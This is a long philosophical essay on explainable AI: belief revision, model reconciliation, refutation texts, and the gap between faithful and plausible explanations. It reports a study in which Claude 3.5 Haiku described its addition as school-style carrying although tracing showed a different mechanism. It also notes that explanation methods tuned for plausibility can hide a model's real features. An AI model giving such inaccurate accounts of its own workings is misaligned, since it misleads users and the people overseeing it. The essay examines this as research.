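One objection to the second premise is that a listener needs the speaker's beliefs to be intelligible, and intelligible beliefs can be false. If the speaker is indoors and a garden sprinkler is wetting her window, the listener does better to assume she mistakenly believes it is raining. The premise is also vague, because nobody knows how to count beliefs and so nobody can say what "most" means.

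Even if the argument succeeds, it requires only shared background beliefs, not agreement on the point the explanation addresses. A doctor might read that a model treats asthma as lowering the risk of death. She takes "asthma" in her usual sense because she assumes that whoever labelled the data shares many of her ordinary beliefs about it, such as that it affects the airways and makes people wheeze. If the label turned out to cover mostly patients with broken legs, she would conclude that it meant something else there. The shared beliefs fix what the claim is about, and without them she could not be surprised by it or think the model wrong.

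Davidson's argument is also about comprehension, and an applicant can know exactly what "your debts were too high" means without understanding the bank's model. The argument is more relevant to Hewitt and colleagues' "sentiment_M", where the shared meaning is in doubt.

### A picture that fits the system's behaviour

In *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, Jacovi and colleagues apply their notion of a coherent picture to explanations of AI systems. By their standard, an explanation succeeds if the explainee's mental model, or picture of the system, stays coherent with what she sees the system do in other cases.

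Suppose an applicant who earns €55,000 and owes €15,000 is refused a loan and hears that her debts were the reason. She concludes that the bank refuses anyone who owes more than €10,000 and approves everyone else. This rule fits her own case and that of a friend who earns €40,000, owes €2,000 and got the loan with a score of 13.6. But the bank refuses a second friend, who earns €30,000, owes only €8,000 and scores 2.4. The applicant's mental model is no longer coherent with what she has seen, so by this standard the explanation failed, even though it was true and agreed with everything she had believed about lending.

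An explanation can also meet this standard while contradicting something the user already believed. If the applicant had been sure the bank looked only at debts, the full formula would have proved her wrong, and she could then have predicted both friends' results.

The weakness of the proposal is that an explainee who sees few cases, or only similar ones, can keep a false picture for a long time. If neither friend had applied, the applicant would have had no reason to doubt her limit of €10,000. Likewise, a doctor can go on assuming that the pneumonia model follows medical knowledge until a patient with asthma gets a surprisingly low score. An explanation that shows her the asthma term earlier contradicts what she believed about the model, and gives her a picture that will still be right when that patient arrives.

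## Explanations that contradict a belief

A doctor who sees the asthma term has to give up her belief that the pneumonia model follows medical knowledge, but she can keep most of what she knows about pneumonia and about the model. Logicians call this belief revision. Much of the theory comes from a 1985 paper by Carlos Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and David Makinson. The theory's central principle is that people should give up as little of what they believe as they can.

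### Choosing what to give up

To revise her beliefs K, a person first adds the new claim E to them. If the result contains a contradiction, she looks for sets of old beliefs whose removal would restore consistency and removes only one of these sets. The revised beliefs are usually written K * E.

Take again the applicant who was certain of approval because she earns €55,000. She believes two things about her bank:

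- Rule: The bank approves everyone whose recorded income is above €50,000.
- Record: The bank has recorded her income as €55,000.

The bank refuses her, so Rule and Record cannot both be true. She can restore consistency by dropping either one. Logic doesn't determine which one she should drop, and neither does the principle of giving up as little as possible, since she gives up one belief either way.

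An explanation can show a user which of her beliefs is wrong. Suppose a bank refuses a loan to a woman who believes that it has correctly recorded her income as 55,000 and that it approves everyone with that income. These beliefs can't both be true, so any explanation of the refusal must contradict at least one of them. If the bank says that a clerk typed 5,500 instead of 55,000, she gives up her belief about the record and keeps her belief about the rule. If the bank says that it also subtracts points for debts, she gives up her belief about the rule and keeps the one about the record.

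A common definition in logic excludes explanations that contradict the user's beliefs. As *Towards the Role of Theory of Mind in Explanation* (2020) states it, E explains an event O given a theory T if T and E are consistent and together imply O. If T consists of the applicant's beliefs and O is her rejection, no E can meet both conditions, because T already implies that the bank approved her. The definition works badly for people whose surprise comes from a false belief, as does Halpern and Pearl's requirement that the explainee consider E possible.

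Vasileiou and Yeoh (2024), in *Human-Aware Belief Revision*, require an explanation to be consistent with the user's beliefs only after the user has revised them. In their example, Alice believes that worried people have insomnia and that Charlie and Diana are both worried. Bob tells her that Charlie does not have insomnia, because he has a coping strategy that protects him. By their definition, Alice understands why Charlie does not have insomnia if this follows from her revised beliefs, K * E.

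Alice can revise her beliefs in more than one way. She might make an exception for Charlie and still expect Diana to have insomnia, or she might drop the rule about worried people and have no opinion about Diana. Vasileiou and Yeoh list every particular conclusion that Alice draws before or after a revision, and measure the size of the revision by the share that changes. The exception changes three of six conclusions, and dropping the rule changes four.

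The definition is too broad to be an account of understanding, because under it a claim can count as its own explanation. Alice would also meet the definition if Bob had told her only that Charlie does not have insomnia, and she had believed him. Having consistent beliefs afterwards is therefore not enough for understanding.

Experiments suggest that people often revise more than they have to. In *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?*, Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2025) asked 62 people to explain the conflict in sets of statements such as "Worried people find it difficult to concentrate", "Alice was worried" and "Alice did not find it difficult to concentrate". In 83% of the 499 explanations that the researchers could classify, participants changed or rejected the general rule, for example by saying that some people have ways of coping. In the other 17%, they denied that Alice had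 been worried.

In a second experiment, 60 other people received explanations of this kind and said how they would revise the statements. About 86% of the revisions went beyond changing the particular fact, usually by changing a rule. However, the explanations already described exceptions to the rules, which makes this result less informative. The third experiment replaced each general rule with several rules about particular cases. One change would have restored consistency in the simplest problems, but participants made 2.14 on average. The extra changes were not necessarily mistakes, because if a coping strategy protects Alice, it may protect other people too, so a rule about one of them also becomes doubtful.

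These experiments show how people revise their beliefs once they accept an explanation, but they don't measure how readily people accept one. The researchers designed the problems so that participants would accept the new information, and told those who received explanations that the source was trustworthy.

### Explaining a plan by correcting the user's model

Some research on planning has developed explanations that correct a user's mistaken beliefs. A planning program looks for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. It uses a model of the task that lists what each action requires, what it changes, and how much time or other resources it uses. People who watch a robot carry out a plan judge the plan by their own model of the task, which may be wrong.

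Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, treat an explanation as a set of changes to the user's model. Let Mᴿ be the robot's model and Mᴴ the user's. C(π, M) is the cost of plan π in model M, and C*(M) is the cost of the cheapest plan in that model. A robot's plan needs explaining if

C(π, Mᴿ) = C*(Mᴿ) but C(π, Mᴴ) > C*(Mᴴ).

The plan is the best one in the robot's model but looks wasteful or impossible in the user's model, Mᴴ. A complete explanation changes Mᴴ into a new model M′ in which the plan π is optimal, so that C(π, M′) = C*(M′). Every change must bring the user's model closer to the robot's, so the robot cannot justify its plan by inventing facts. Chakraborti and colleagues look for the complete explanation with the fewest changes.

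The example is a robot called Fetch that has to carry a block to another place. It must tuck in its arm and crouch before it moves, or it may topple over. Tucking the arm also lowers its body. The user knows none of this. The table assumes every action costs 1.

| Model | Moving requires | Tucking the arm | Cheapest plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's | Tucked arm, crouched body | Tucks the arm and lowers the body | Pick up, tuck, move, put down (cost 4) |
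| User's, before | Neither | Tucks the arm | Pick up, move, put down (cost 3) |
| User's, after | Tucked arm | Tucks the arm | Pick up, tuck, move, put down (cost 4) |

The smallest complete explanation is that the robot needs its arm tucked to move. This explanation has to contradict the user's model, because otherwise she would still see tucking the arm as a wasted step. The robot could avoid explaining itself by following the plan she expects, but then it might fall over.

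The user's model is still wrong about crouching, so a later correction can invalidate the explanation. Suppose she learns that moving requires a crouched body, but not that tucking the arm lowers the body. She will then expect a separate crouching step and conclude that the robot's plan cannot work. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation monotonic if no further correction from the robot's model can invalidate it. Here a monotonic explanation must tell her both that moving requires a tucked arm and that tucking the arm lowers the body.

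The method assumes that the robot knows the user's model and that the user can plan as well as the robot. There may be several smallest explanations, and *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), a survey of the field, reports that users value some of them more than others even when they are equivalent in theory. According to *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026), user studies with plans drawn on maps found that people understood such explanations and thought them necessary. The same work questions whether the plan must be the best possible. In hybrid systems, where some quantities change continuously while others jump, no algorithm can always find the best plan.

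Logic-based versions replace the two models with two lists of sentences. In *On the Relationship Between KR Approaches for Explainable Planning* (2020), an explanation consists of sentences from the system's list that, when added to the user's list, make a conclusion follow from it too. If they contradict her list, the update restores consistency by removing only sentences she already had. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) allows for uncertainty about what the user believes. Its explanations can have two parts, one with facts to add and one identifying her false beliefs.

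Both versions always resolve a contradiction in the system's favour, and the probabilistic one explicitly assumes that the system's list is the truth about the task. That is a poor assumption for a robot with a camera, which may have failed to see something.

*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes a wheelchair-mounted robot arm that helps people with severe motor impairments. When a user asks why the arm cannot do something, a language model compares the question with the robot's records. It checks whether the records include this kind of object, whether the robot can see one now, and whether something else has to happen before the action is possible. The robot therefore does not need a full model of what the user believes.

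The user can then correct the robot. If it says that it can't open a drawer because the drawer is already open, she can reply that the drawer is closed, and the robot updates its record. This works only for facts about the current scene, since teaching the robot a new skill or a new kind of object usually takes an expert.

In the drawer example, the user knows better than the robot whether the drawer is open, so she can correct its record. But she would be wrong to reject the robot's explanation of its own behaviour, which was accurate because it had the drawer recorded as open.

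Language models can also look for explanations that resolve a contradiction without anyone giving up a belief. *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (2026) gave 13 models pairs of statements that seem to contradict each other and asked for an explanation that would make the second follow from the first. Longer reasoning was associated with less success. An invented explanation can pass this test as well as a true one, so a system that learned to do well on it might become good at making users feel that none of their beliefs were wrong.

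### Feedback that changes the explanation

Users of a classifier, a model that sorts cases into classes, may also disagree with its explanations. In *Advancing Interactive Explainable AI via Belief Change Theory*, Rago and Martinez (2024) use belief revision to work out what should happen in that case. Their system stores two kinds of rules: records of how the classifier sorted particular cases, and general rules that explain its behaviour. A user gives feedback by stating another rule.

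In one example, each case has up to three features and belongs to class 1, 2 or 3. The system has records of six cases. One of its explanations is that a case with feature 2 or feature 3 is never in class 3. A user replies that a case with feature 3 alone belongs in class 3. No recorded case has feature 3 alone, so her reply contradicts the explanation but none of the records. The system could accept her feedback by narrowing the explanation to cases that have feature 2, or features 1 and 3 together, which still fits all the records.

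Another user says that a case with all three features belongs in class 2. This contradicts a record, because the classifier put that very case in class 1. Whether the system should give way depends, for Rago and Martinez, on who is speaking and when:

- During development, a developer's correction takes priority, even over the records.
- During evaluation by a group of users, feedback and existing rules have similar weight. The system might protect the records and adjust the explanations.
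- After release to the public, existing rules take priority, and the system accepts only feedback, or parts of it, that fit them.

Rago and Martinez warn that accepting part of a rule could introduce bias, for instance if the system applies a correction to only one ethnic group.

Another problem with letting feedback override the stored rules is that the revision doesn't change the classifier. If the system revises its rules to put a case in class 2, the user will be satisfied, but the classifier will still put it in class 1. Rago and Martinez suggest measuring the gap between the rules and the classifier to decide when to retrain the classifier. Until someone retrains it, the explanation describes what the user thinks the classifier should do.

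### Students who kept their old beliefs

A person may also protect her old beliefs by reinterpreting the explanation. Science teachers know this problem well. In *Accommodation of a Scientific Conception* (1982), Posner, Strike and colleagues set out a theory of how students replace one central idea with another that contradicts it. They name four conditions:

- The student is dissatisfied with the old idea.
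- The new idea is intelligible, so she can form a coherent picture of what it says.
- The new idea is initially plausible. It seems able to solve problems that the old one could not, and it fits other things she accepts.
- The new idea is fruitful, meaning that it opens up further questions.

Posner and colleagues insist that an idea can be intelligible without being plausible. Intelligibility is close to comprehension, while plausibility is close to a readiness to accept the idea. In their theory, agreement with other beliefs is one source of plausibility, but not the only one.

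They illustrate the theory with interviews about Einstein's special relativity, which says that time passes at different rates for observers moving relative to one another. One student, CP, read a derivation showing that two clocks would show different times, but still held that "Time only goes at one rate". To make the result fit, she compared it to potential energy, whose value depends on where one sets zero. A tutor on the course, SL, accepted that moving rods shrink but thought they only looked shorter.

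CP and SL had both made relativity consistent with what they already believed, and both had misunderstood it. Another student, HU, had trouble at first with the idea that lengths change. He accepted it because experiments with short-lived particles called mesons agreed with Einstein's predictions and not with Newton's. HU had not mastered the theory either, since he drew a false conclusion from it elsewhere in the interview. But unlike CP and SL, he had given up a belief that the theory contradicts. A few interviews can't establish a general theory of learning, but they show how wanting a new theory to agree with existing beliefs can get in the way of understanding it.

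### Texts that say what is wrong

People can learn from a text that openly contradicts their beliefs. Much of the evidence comes from refutation texts, which state a common misconception, say that it is wrong and then give the correct account, often with an explanation. Danielson, Jacobson and colleagues (2024), in *The effectiveness of refutation text in confronting scientific misconceptions*, combined 76 studies that compared refutation texts with non-refuting texts on the same kinds of topic. Readers consistently learned more from the refutation texts. The researchers also examined 26 features of the texts, readers and study designs, and found none that strengthened or weakened the effect.

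An ordinary science text also contradicts a reader's misconception by giving the correct account, but she may not notice the conflict. One theory is that refutation texts work because they bring the old belief and the new one to mind together, so the reader can compare them. Danielson and colleagues discuss a rival possibility, that these texts simply explain causes better. Under either explanation, people still learned from texts that openly contradicted their beliefs.

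The studies mostly measured whether readers ended up with accurate beliefs, which doesn't show that they understood the subject. They also dealt mainly with single misconceptions, such as a false belief about vaccines. Danielson and colleagues note that most researchers in the field expect deeply rooted ideas to need longer and more interactive teaching. The effect that earlier researchers feared, in which a refutation strengthens the belief it is meant to correct, appears to be rare and small.

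People often keep part of an old belief after it has been corrected. *Debunking*, a meta-analysis covering 6,878 participants, found that messages correcting misinformation had large effects, but that the misinformation continued to influence people afterwards. It persisted more strongly when people had come up with reasons to support it. An applicant who has thought of reasons why banks would reward heavy use of credit will probably be harder to correct than one who only heard the claim from a friend.

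### Consistency before and after

An explanation can help a person understand something even if it contradicts what they believed beforehand. People do come to understand events that their beliefs had ruled out, as researchers did when they gave up the acid theory of ulcers.

The case for requiring consistency after the explanation is stronger. Suppose the applicant accepts that debts count against her but still believes that the bank approves everyone with a recorded income above €50,000. If she is asked about a friend with a high income and large debts, she has grounds for predicting both an approval and a refusal. She cannot use the explanation until she gives up the old rule. The requirement covers only beliefs that bear on the decision, since contradictions among her other beliefs would do no harm.

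She could also restore consistency by rejecting the explanation, or by reinterpreting it as CP did. So the requirement must be that she keeps the explanation, in the sense in which it is true, and that her other relevant beliefs are consistent with it.

A critic can object that some explanations are too far from what a person believes for her to understand them. Posner and colleagues write that a person's central concepts can make competing ones seem "not just wrong but virtually unintelligible". If an explanation contradicts enough of what someone believes, she may have nothing to connect it to. The explanation would then have to agree with at least a large part of her prior beliefs for her to understand it.

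Some explanations are remote only because they use concepts the person lacks, so they don't conflict with her beliefs. The rest of the objection is partly right. If everything the applicant believes about banks is false and she replaces all of it with the bank's formula, her beliefs become consistent, but she still has to know what a debt is and how to subtract to use the formula. So some of her earlier beliefs must survive. Posner and colleagues likewise hold that even in a major reorganization, people keep many of their concepts, which then guide the change.

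An explanation needs some prior beliefs to connect to, but it can contradict others, including the one that made the event surprising. Physicists learn relativity even though it contradicts beliefs about time that most people have never questioned. Posner and colleagues describe this kind of learning as gradual, with false starts and reversals, and mention four to six years for the training of a physicist.

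The objection is strongest where time is short. A teacher can spread a large change in beliefs over many lessons. The order still matters, as it does for the Fetch user who hears about crouching before she knows that tucking lowers the robot's body. A refused applicant may get one screen of text, which is probably enough to correct her belief about the €50,000 limit. But if she thinks the model judges her character as a loan officer would, she may have to change many beliefs at once, and one message is unlikely to be enough.

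## Truth to the system and agreement with the user

One message from the bank could be enough if it told this applicant something she already believes. She thinks the model judges character, so the bank might write that the system doubted her sense of responsibility. She would probably accept this, but it would be false, because the model only adds points for income and subtracts points for debts. XAI researchers would call such an explanation plausible but not faithful.

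### Two separate properties

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the system did, and it depends only on the explanation and the system. Plausibility is how convincing or expected an explanation seems, so it depends on the explanation and the person who receives it. The bank's message is equally unfaithful whoever reads it, but a developer who knows the formula would find it absurd.

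An explanation can match a system's outputs without matching its process. If the explanation is a surrogate model that makes its own predictions, researchers can measure how well the outputs match:

fidelity = cases in which the surrogate and the model agree / all cases tested.

Adding six sevens gives the same result as remembering that 6 × 7 is 42. Repeated addition therefore has perfect fidelity as an explanation of how someone who knows her multiplication tables finds such products, but it does not describe what she does. Nauta and colleagues also separate correctness from completeness, since an explanation can contain "nothing but the truth" about a model without containing "the whole truth".

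Faithfulness and plausibility can each occur without the other:

| | Plausible to most people | Implausible to most people |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | A language model names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas because it links Dallas to Texas and Texas to Austin. | An image classifier tells wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. |
| **Unfaithful** | A language model adds 36 and 59 by carrying the one. | A bank's model refuses an applicant because she applied on a Tuesday, although it uses only income and debts. |

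The snow example comes from the researchers who developed LIME. *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher, 2022) recounts how LIME showed that the classifier relied on a coincidence in its training photographs and would fail on other pictures. Most people would find this explanation strange because they expect a classifier to use the animal's features. Someone who had collected the photographs and noticed all the snow might find it plausible.

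The two examples with language models come from Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. To test whether the model used Texas as an intermediate step, they suppressed its internal representation of Texas and activated the one for California. The model then answered "Sacramento". They also found that a shortcut contributed to the original answer, so the explanation in the table is true but incomplete.

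### How a language model added 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model the company released in October 2024. Many of its neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret, so the researchers trained a replacement for part of the network. The replacement has 30 million units. Few are active at any one time, and many respond to something a person can recognize. To study arithmetic, they recorded the units' activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. This can show, for example, that a unit responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. The researchers then traced which units influenced which on the way to an answer.

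For 36 + 59, they found two main paths:

- A rough path estimates the size of the result. A unit for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activates a unit for sums near 92.
- An exact path finds the last digit. A unit for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activates a unit for sums ending in 5.

The paths run in parallel and combine at the end to give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to the estimate of 92. The estimate can be quite rough, since anything between 90 and 100 is closer to 95 than to 85 or 105. The model doesn't need to carry a one, because the estimate covers the whole sum and not just the tens.

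The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, "carried the 1", and added the tens, which is the method schools teach. They traced the answer in this conversation too and found the same units as before, so the model had not switched to the school method when the wording changed.

The reply is partly right. Like many people, the model has memorized that 6 and 9 make a number ending in 5. But the researchers' diagram shows no carried one and no separate addition of the tens. The two methods would give different answers if a researcher made the model treat the last digits as 1 and 2 but left the rough estimate alone. The school method would give 83, because there would be nothing to carry. Parallel paths should give 93, the number ending in 3 that is closest to the estimate of 92.

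Lindsey and colleagues did a related experiment on the original model. The unit for 6 and 9 is also active when the model completes a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, whose volume numbers count from 1959, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this unit with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the unit supplies the last digit, but it does not rule out carrying, because 9 and 9 also make more than ten and the school method would also give 1998.

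The case against carrying therefore rests mainly on the diagram, which is incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even their successful diagrams capture only a small part of what the model does. Other work suggests that language models do not add the way schoolchildren do. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as positions on a kind of helix. They propose that the models add by combining these positions, somewhat as a person adds hours on a clock face.

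Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model was trained. It learned to explain arithmetic by imitating the explanations in its training texts, but it developed its method of adding separately, as training adjusted its parameters until the answers were right. If so, the model would probably have given the same reply whatever method it used, and the reply's plausibility is no evidence that it is faithful.

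### Does understanding have to rest on truths?

If a user believes the model's reply, the user has a false belief about how the model adds. Philosophers disagree about how much a person can get wrong about a subject and still understand it. In *Objectual Understanding, Factivity and Belief*, Carter and Gordon (2016) consider the strict view that all of a person's beliefs about a subject must be true for the person to understand it. On this view, the user does not understand how the model adds. Carter and Gordon reject the view because it also implies that an expert with one wrong belief about a minor point does not understand her field.

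They also reject the opposite extreme, which allows understanding without any true beliefs. That view would count a delusion as understanding as long as its parts fitted together. It also conflicts with how people talk. If we learned that someone had studied quantum mechanics from books full of false information, we would stop saying that she understood it.

Carter and Gordon favour a position between these extremes, which they take from Kvanvig. A person's central beliefs about a subject must be true, but she can be wrong about less important points. They do not settle what makes a belief central, but they mention Daniel Wilkenfeld's proposal that it depends on practical context. A mistake about the carried one might then be minor for a teacher who only wants to know whether the model gets two-digit sums right, but central for a researcher who wants to know how it does so. In either case,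 it makes no difference how natural the user finds the idea of carrying.

Elgin goes further and argues that some falsehoods contribute to understanding. The ideal gas law treats molecules as points that do not attract one another. No real gas is like this, but the law makes it easier to see how pressure, volume and temperature depend on each other. Elgin calls such idealizations "felicitous falsehoods" and considers them essential to science.

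The model's explanation that it carried the one doesn't seem to be a useful falsehood like the gas law. The gas law leaves out things that make little difference under ordinary conditions, whereas the model's reply describes a different mechanism from the one the researchers found. A user who believes the reply can predict that the model will answer 95, but she could have predicted this without it, because she can add and knows that the model usually adds correctly.

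A person can also understand something false while knowing that it is false. Carter and Gordon imagine Helena, a student who masters Ptolemy's astronomy, in which the sun moves around the earth. If she knows that the theory is wrong, she believes that according to Ptolemy the sun moves around the earth, and this belief is true. Carter and Gordon say that if she takes the theory literally, she does not understand even the theory. This is hard to accept, since it seems to imply that Ptolemy did not understand his own astronomy.

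Their point about qualified beliefs is still useful for explanations of AI systems. "According to a simplified model, your debts mattered most" can be true when "your debts mattered most" is false. But the applicant has to remember the qualification, and she has little reason to if she already expected her debts to matter most. A false explanation is therefore especially easy to take literally when it seems natural.

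### Páez's argument for dropping the truth requirement

Páez argued in 2019 that researchers who want to make opaque models understandable should stop requiring explanations to be true. He starts from science, where both the claim being explained and the explanation have to be true. Otherwise chemists could still explain fire by phlogiston, a substance that burning materials were once thought to release. A true explanation of a neural network's decision would require access to what produced it, which Páez thinks people lack even if they can examine the training data and every parameter. He concludes that people generally can't give true explanations of single decisions. But scientists gain understanding from models and thought experiments that are literally false, so users of AI systems could also gain understanding from false explanations.

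The addition study shows that researchers have since gained some of the access that Páez thought impossible. It also supports him in one way, because its evidence that the model does not carry a one comes from an idealization. The replacement network only approximates Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the researchers mark the places where the two differ as errors that they cannot interpret. But Lindsey and colleagues can test their idealization by changing something in the original model and checking whether the output changes as they predicted, whereas the model's reply about carrying had passed no such test.

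Páez's argument is weaker where it moves from the lack of true explanations to the value of false ones. If nobody can truly explain a decision, perhaps nobody understands it. Páez acknowledges that the truth requirement is harder to give up for understanding-why than for objectual understanding, and a refused applicant wants to know why one decision went against her. He also does not defend every falsehood. He thinks a false model is valuable when it gives people indirect access to facts they could not otherwise discover. The bank's message about the applicant's sense of responsibility gives her no access to facts about the model, however natural she finds it.

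### Fleisher on idealizations and rationalizations

Some researchers consider post-hoc explanations little better than that message. Babic and colleagues call their apparent advantage "fool's gold" and say that they produce "ersatz understanding", a false impression of understanding the model better. Fleisher calls this the rationalization objection and states it as an argument:

1. A post-hoc explanation uses a model that does not compute the same function as the original.
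2. This model does not match the original perfectly.
3. An explanation with both of these faults probably gives no significant degree of understanding.
4. So post-hoc explanations do not give a significant degree of understanding.

Fleisher replies that idealized scientific models have the same two faults and still provide understanding. Students who learn Newton's mechanics come to understand, to a significant degree, why objects fall, although general relativity is more accurate. In Fleisher's account, an explanation consists of information about causal patterns, meaning how one thing would change if another did. A person gains understanding if they accept the explanation and can use this information.

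Suppose the bank's actual model is a neural network, and the formula in the loan example is LIME's approximation of it, fitted to cases like the applicant's. The formula gives her 4 points and predicts that paying off €5,000 would raise her score to 10, just enough for a loan. The network would give her 10.2 after that payment. The formula misdescribes the network's calculation, but it captures a real pattern that she can use.

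Now suppose she pays off all €15,000. The formula predicts a score of 22, but the network might give her only 7, because it has learned to give low scores to people who have no debts. The approximation now misleads her, although it helped her with a small change. She is unlikely to suspect this, since she expects that owing nothing can only help.

Fleisher therefore defends a false explanation only to the extent that the pattern it describes holds. He says that a LIME model must be highly faithful for cases similar to the one it explains. He also sets a stricter standard for explanations meant to justify a decision. If the bank tells an applicant that it refused her because her income was too low, her income must really have driven the decision.

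Whether an idealization informs or deceives the applicant depends on which questions she uses it to answer and whether she knows where it stops being reliable. The bank could tell her that the formula holds only for changes in debt of up to €5,000. The model's reply about carrying is worse than LIME's formula, because nobody fitted the reply to the model's behaviour and nothing indicated that it was only an approximation.

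Fleisher does suggest that explanations should make people's beliefs about how a model works more coherent, because many philosophers regard coherence as a requirement for understanding. This standard does not favour explanations that people find natural. For someone who has seen the wolf classifier mislabel several huskies in snow, the explanation about snow connects all these errors, even though she would not have expected it.

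### Human expectations as a measure of quality

Many researchers have nevertheless scored explanations by how closely they match what people expect. Nauta and colleagues describe several ways to do this. For written explanations, researchers count how many words and phrases overlap with an explanation that a person wrote. For feature attributions, they can check whether the method ranks the features in the same order as people do. For images, they often compare a saliency map with an outline of the object. One common measure divides the area that the two share by the total area they cover:

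overlap = pixels in both / pixels in either.

Suppose a husky covers 3,000 pixels of a photograph and a saliency map highlights 2,000 pixels, 1,500 of them on the dog. The highlighted area and the dog together cover 3,500 pixels, so the overlap is 1,500/3,500, or about 0.43. Another measure, the pointing game, depends only on whether a point the explanation selects falls on the object.

A map that highlights only snow scores 0 on both measures. But if the classifier relies on snow, this map should do well on a test of faithfulness. In one such test, researchers cover the highlighted pixels and measure how much the model's output changes. Covering the snow would change the output much more than covering the dog.

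A method could even get a high score for overlap without examining the classifier. A program that finds the dog in every photograph would score close to 1 for any classifier, including the one that relies on snow. Nauta and colleagues report a similar real case from Adebayo and colleagues, who showed that saliency maps can look very much like the output of an edge detector, which traces the outlines in a picture without using the classifier. People could easily mistake the highlighted outlines for an explanation. Adebayo and colleagues therefore proposed randomizing the model's parameters and checking whether the map changes. A map that stays the same cannot be describing what the model learned, though one that changes may still be wrong.

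Nauta and colleagues therefore list correctness and coherence as separate properties. They cite Jacovi and Goldberg, who argued in 2020 that a plausible explanation may not reflect the model's reasoning and that researchers should evaluate the two separately. They also cite Ancona and colleagues, who argue that tests with users favour simple explanations close to what users expect and penalize methods that may reflect the network better. Gilpin and colleagues, whom they cite as well, consider it unethical to optimize explanations so that they hide a model's undesirable attributes. A method tuned for plausibility could do this without anyone intending it, because it would learn to leave out features that users find implausible, such as snow in the wolf classifier and asthma in the pneumonia model.

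These warnings apply to much published work. Nauta and colleagues found that, of 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explanation method, a third offered only examples as evidence. Another 73 measured exactly one of the twelve properties, often coherence.

The 2025 VXAI framework by Dembinsky and colleagues also separates plausibility from fidelity, treating plausibility as part of how people perceive an explanation and fidelity as part of its technical quality. Of its 41 groups of metrics, 12 measure plausibility, while 18 measure fidelity directly and 3 more measure it partly.

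The largest group, with 119 sources, counts towards both faithfulness and plausibility. It compares explanations with a known right answer, and the source of that answer determines which of the two is measured. If people have marked the parts of an image they consider relevant, the comparison measures plausibility. But researchers can create artificial data in which only one feature predicts the label. A model that is almost always right on such data must be using that feature, so comparing the explanation with that feature measures faithfulness. Nauta and colleagues stress that researchers have to check that the model does use it, for example by confirming that its accuracy is nearly perfect.

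Dembinsky and colleagues also consider people who judge a saliency map only by whether it looks plausible. The model may be right or wrong, and so may the explanation. They say such people reach the right conclusion in only one of these four combinations. This may be too strict, because a person who sees highlighted snow and blames the classifier would also be right. But she would be guessing, since a faulty explanation method could have produced the same map.

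Plausibility could still be indirect evidence of faithfulness if accurate models solved problems the way people do. A classifier that reliably recognizes dogs would then have to rely on the dog in the image, and a map highlighting the dog would probably be correct. This inference is reasonable where a task has only one practical method. Addition may seem like such a task to people who learned one method at school, but Claude 3.5 Haiku reached the right answer in another way.

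### Are implausible explanations useless?

There is also a practical argument for measuring plausibility, since an explanation helps nobody if people ignore it. A doctor with ten minutes for each patient, for example, cannot investigate every odd saliency map. Miller reports that people more readily accept explanations that fit their beliefs, so a faithful but strange explanation may go unused when a familiar, slightly less faithful one might have led to a better decision.

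This argument fails for people who check a system, such as auditors and developers, because an implausible explanation is often the most useful one to them. If someone had replaced the asthma rule with a more plausible rule about age, the pneumonia team would have lost the warning that made them reject the neural network.

The argument is more convincing for patients and applicants, who have less time and usually cannot investigate. But it doesn't justify a bank telling them something false. A surprising explanation can include the reason it is surprising. For example, a hospital could tell a doctor that the model treats asthma as lowering the risk, probably because patients with asthma received intensive care.

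A decision often also has several faithful explanations, and plausibility can help in choosing between them. Under the original loan formula, the bank can truthfully tell the applicant either how much more she would have needed to earn or how much less she would have needed to owe. It could reasonably choose the explanation about debt if she already suspects that her debts were the problem.

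## Prior beliefs and what people infer from an explanation

An applicant can find the bank's explanation plausible and still draw a wrong conclusion from it, for example that her income made no difference. Researchers therefore usually test what people learn from an explanation by asking them to predict what the system will do.

### Why the first guess matters

In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Hase and Bansal distinguish two prediction tests. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the system's output. In counterfactual simulation, she sees an input, the output and an explanation, then predicts the output for a changed version of the input. For example, an applicant might read why the bank refused her, then predict what it would decide if she owed €5,000 less. The second test is harder to pass without understanding the system, because an explanation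 such as "your debts were too high" reveals the original decision but not the new one.

Hase and Bansal measured how well people predicted a model's outputs before and after seeing explanations. Without the first measurement, a good score might only reflect what people already believed, since almost anyone can guess that a bank will approve a loan for someone with a high income and no debts. Hase and Bansal also asked people to rate the explanations, and the ratings did not predict how much an explanation helped in the counterfactual test.

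Four experiments from 2023 show how much people's prior knowledge can contribute to their scores. Participants studied 16 of an app's decisions, each with an explanation, and then faced 16 new cases without explanations. Some participants had an app that judged whether people were over the legal alcohol limit for driving, based on their weight, gender, stomach fullness, units of alcohol and time spent drinking. Others had an app that judged whether chemicals were safe to handle. The researchers made the chemical cases by renaming the features of the alcohol cases; for example, units of alcohol became pH. The two apps therefore followed the same logic, but most people have prior beliefs only about the effects of alcohol.

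In the first experiment, 177 people predicted the decisions of an app that was always right. In a later one, 184 people did the same for an app whose decisions and explanations the researchers had reversed. For example, this app might report that a man was under the limit because he drank on an empty stomach.

| Correct predictions | Alcohol app | Chemical app |
|---|---|---|
| App always right | 66% | 56% |
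| App always wrong | 42% | 52% |

People who had just seen the alcohol app make 16 wrong decisions predicted its decisions less accurately than a coin toss would (50%), yet they were more confident than people with the chemical app. They seem to have predicted what a sensible app would decide.

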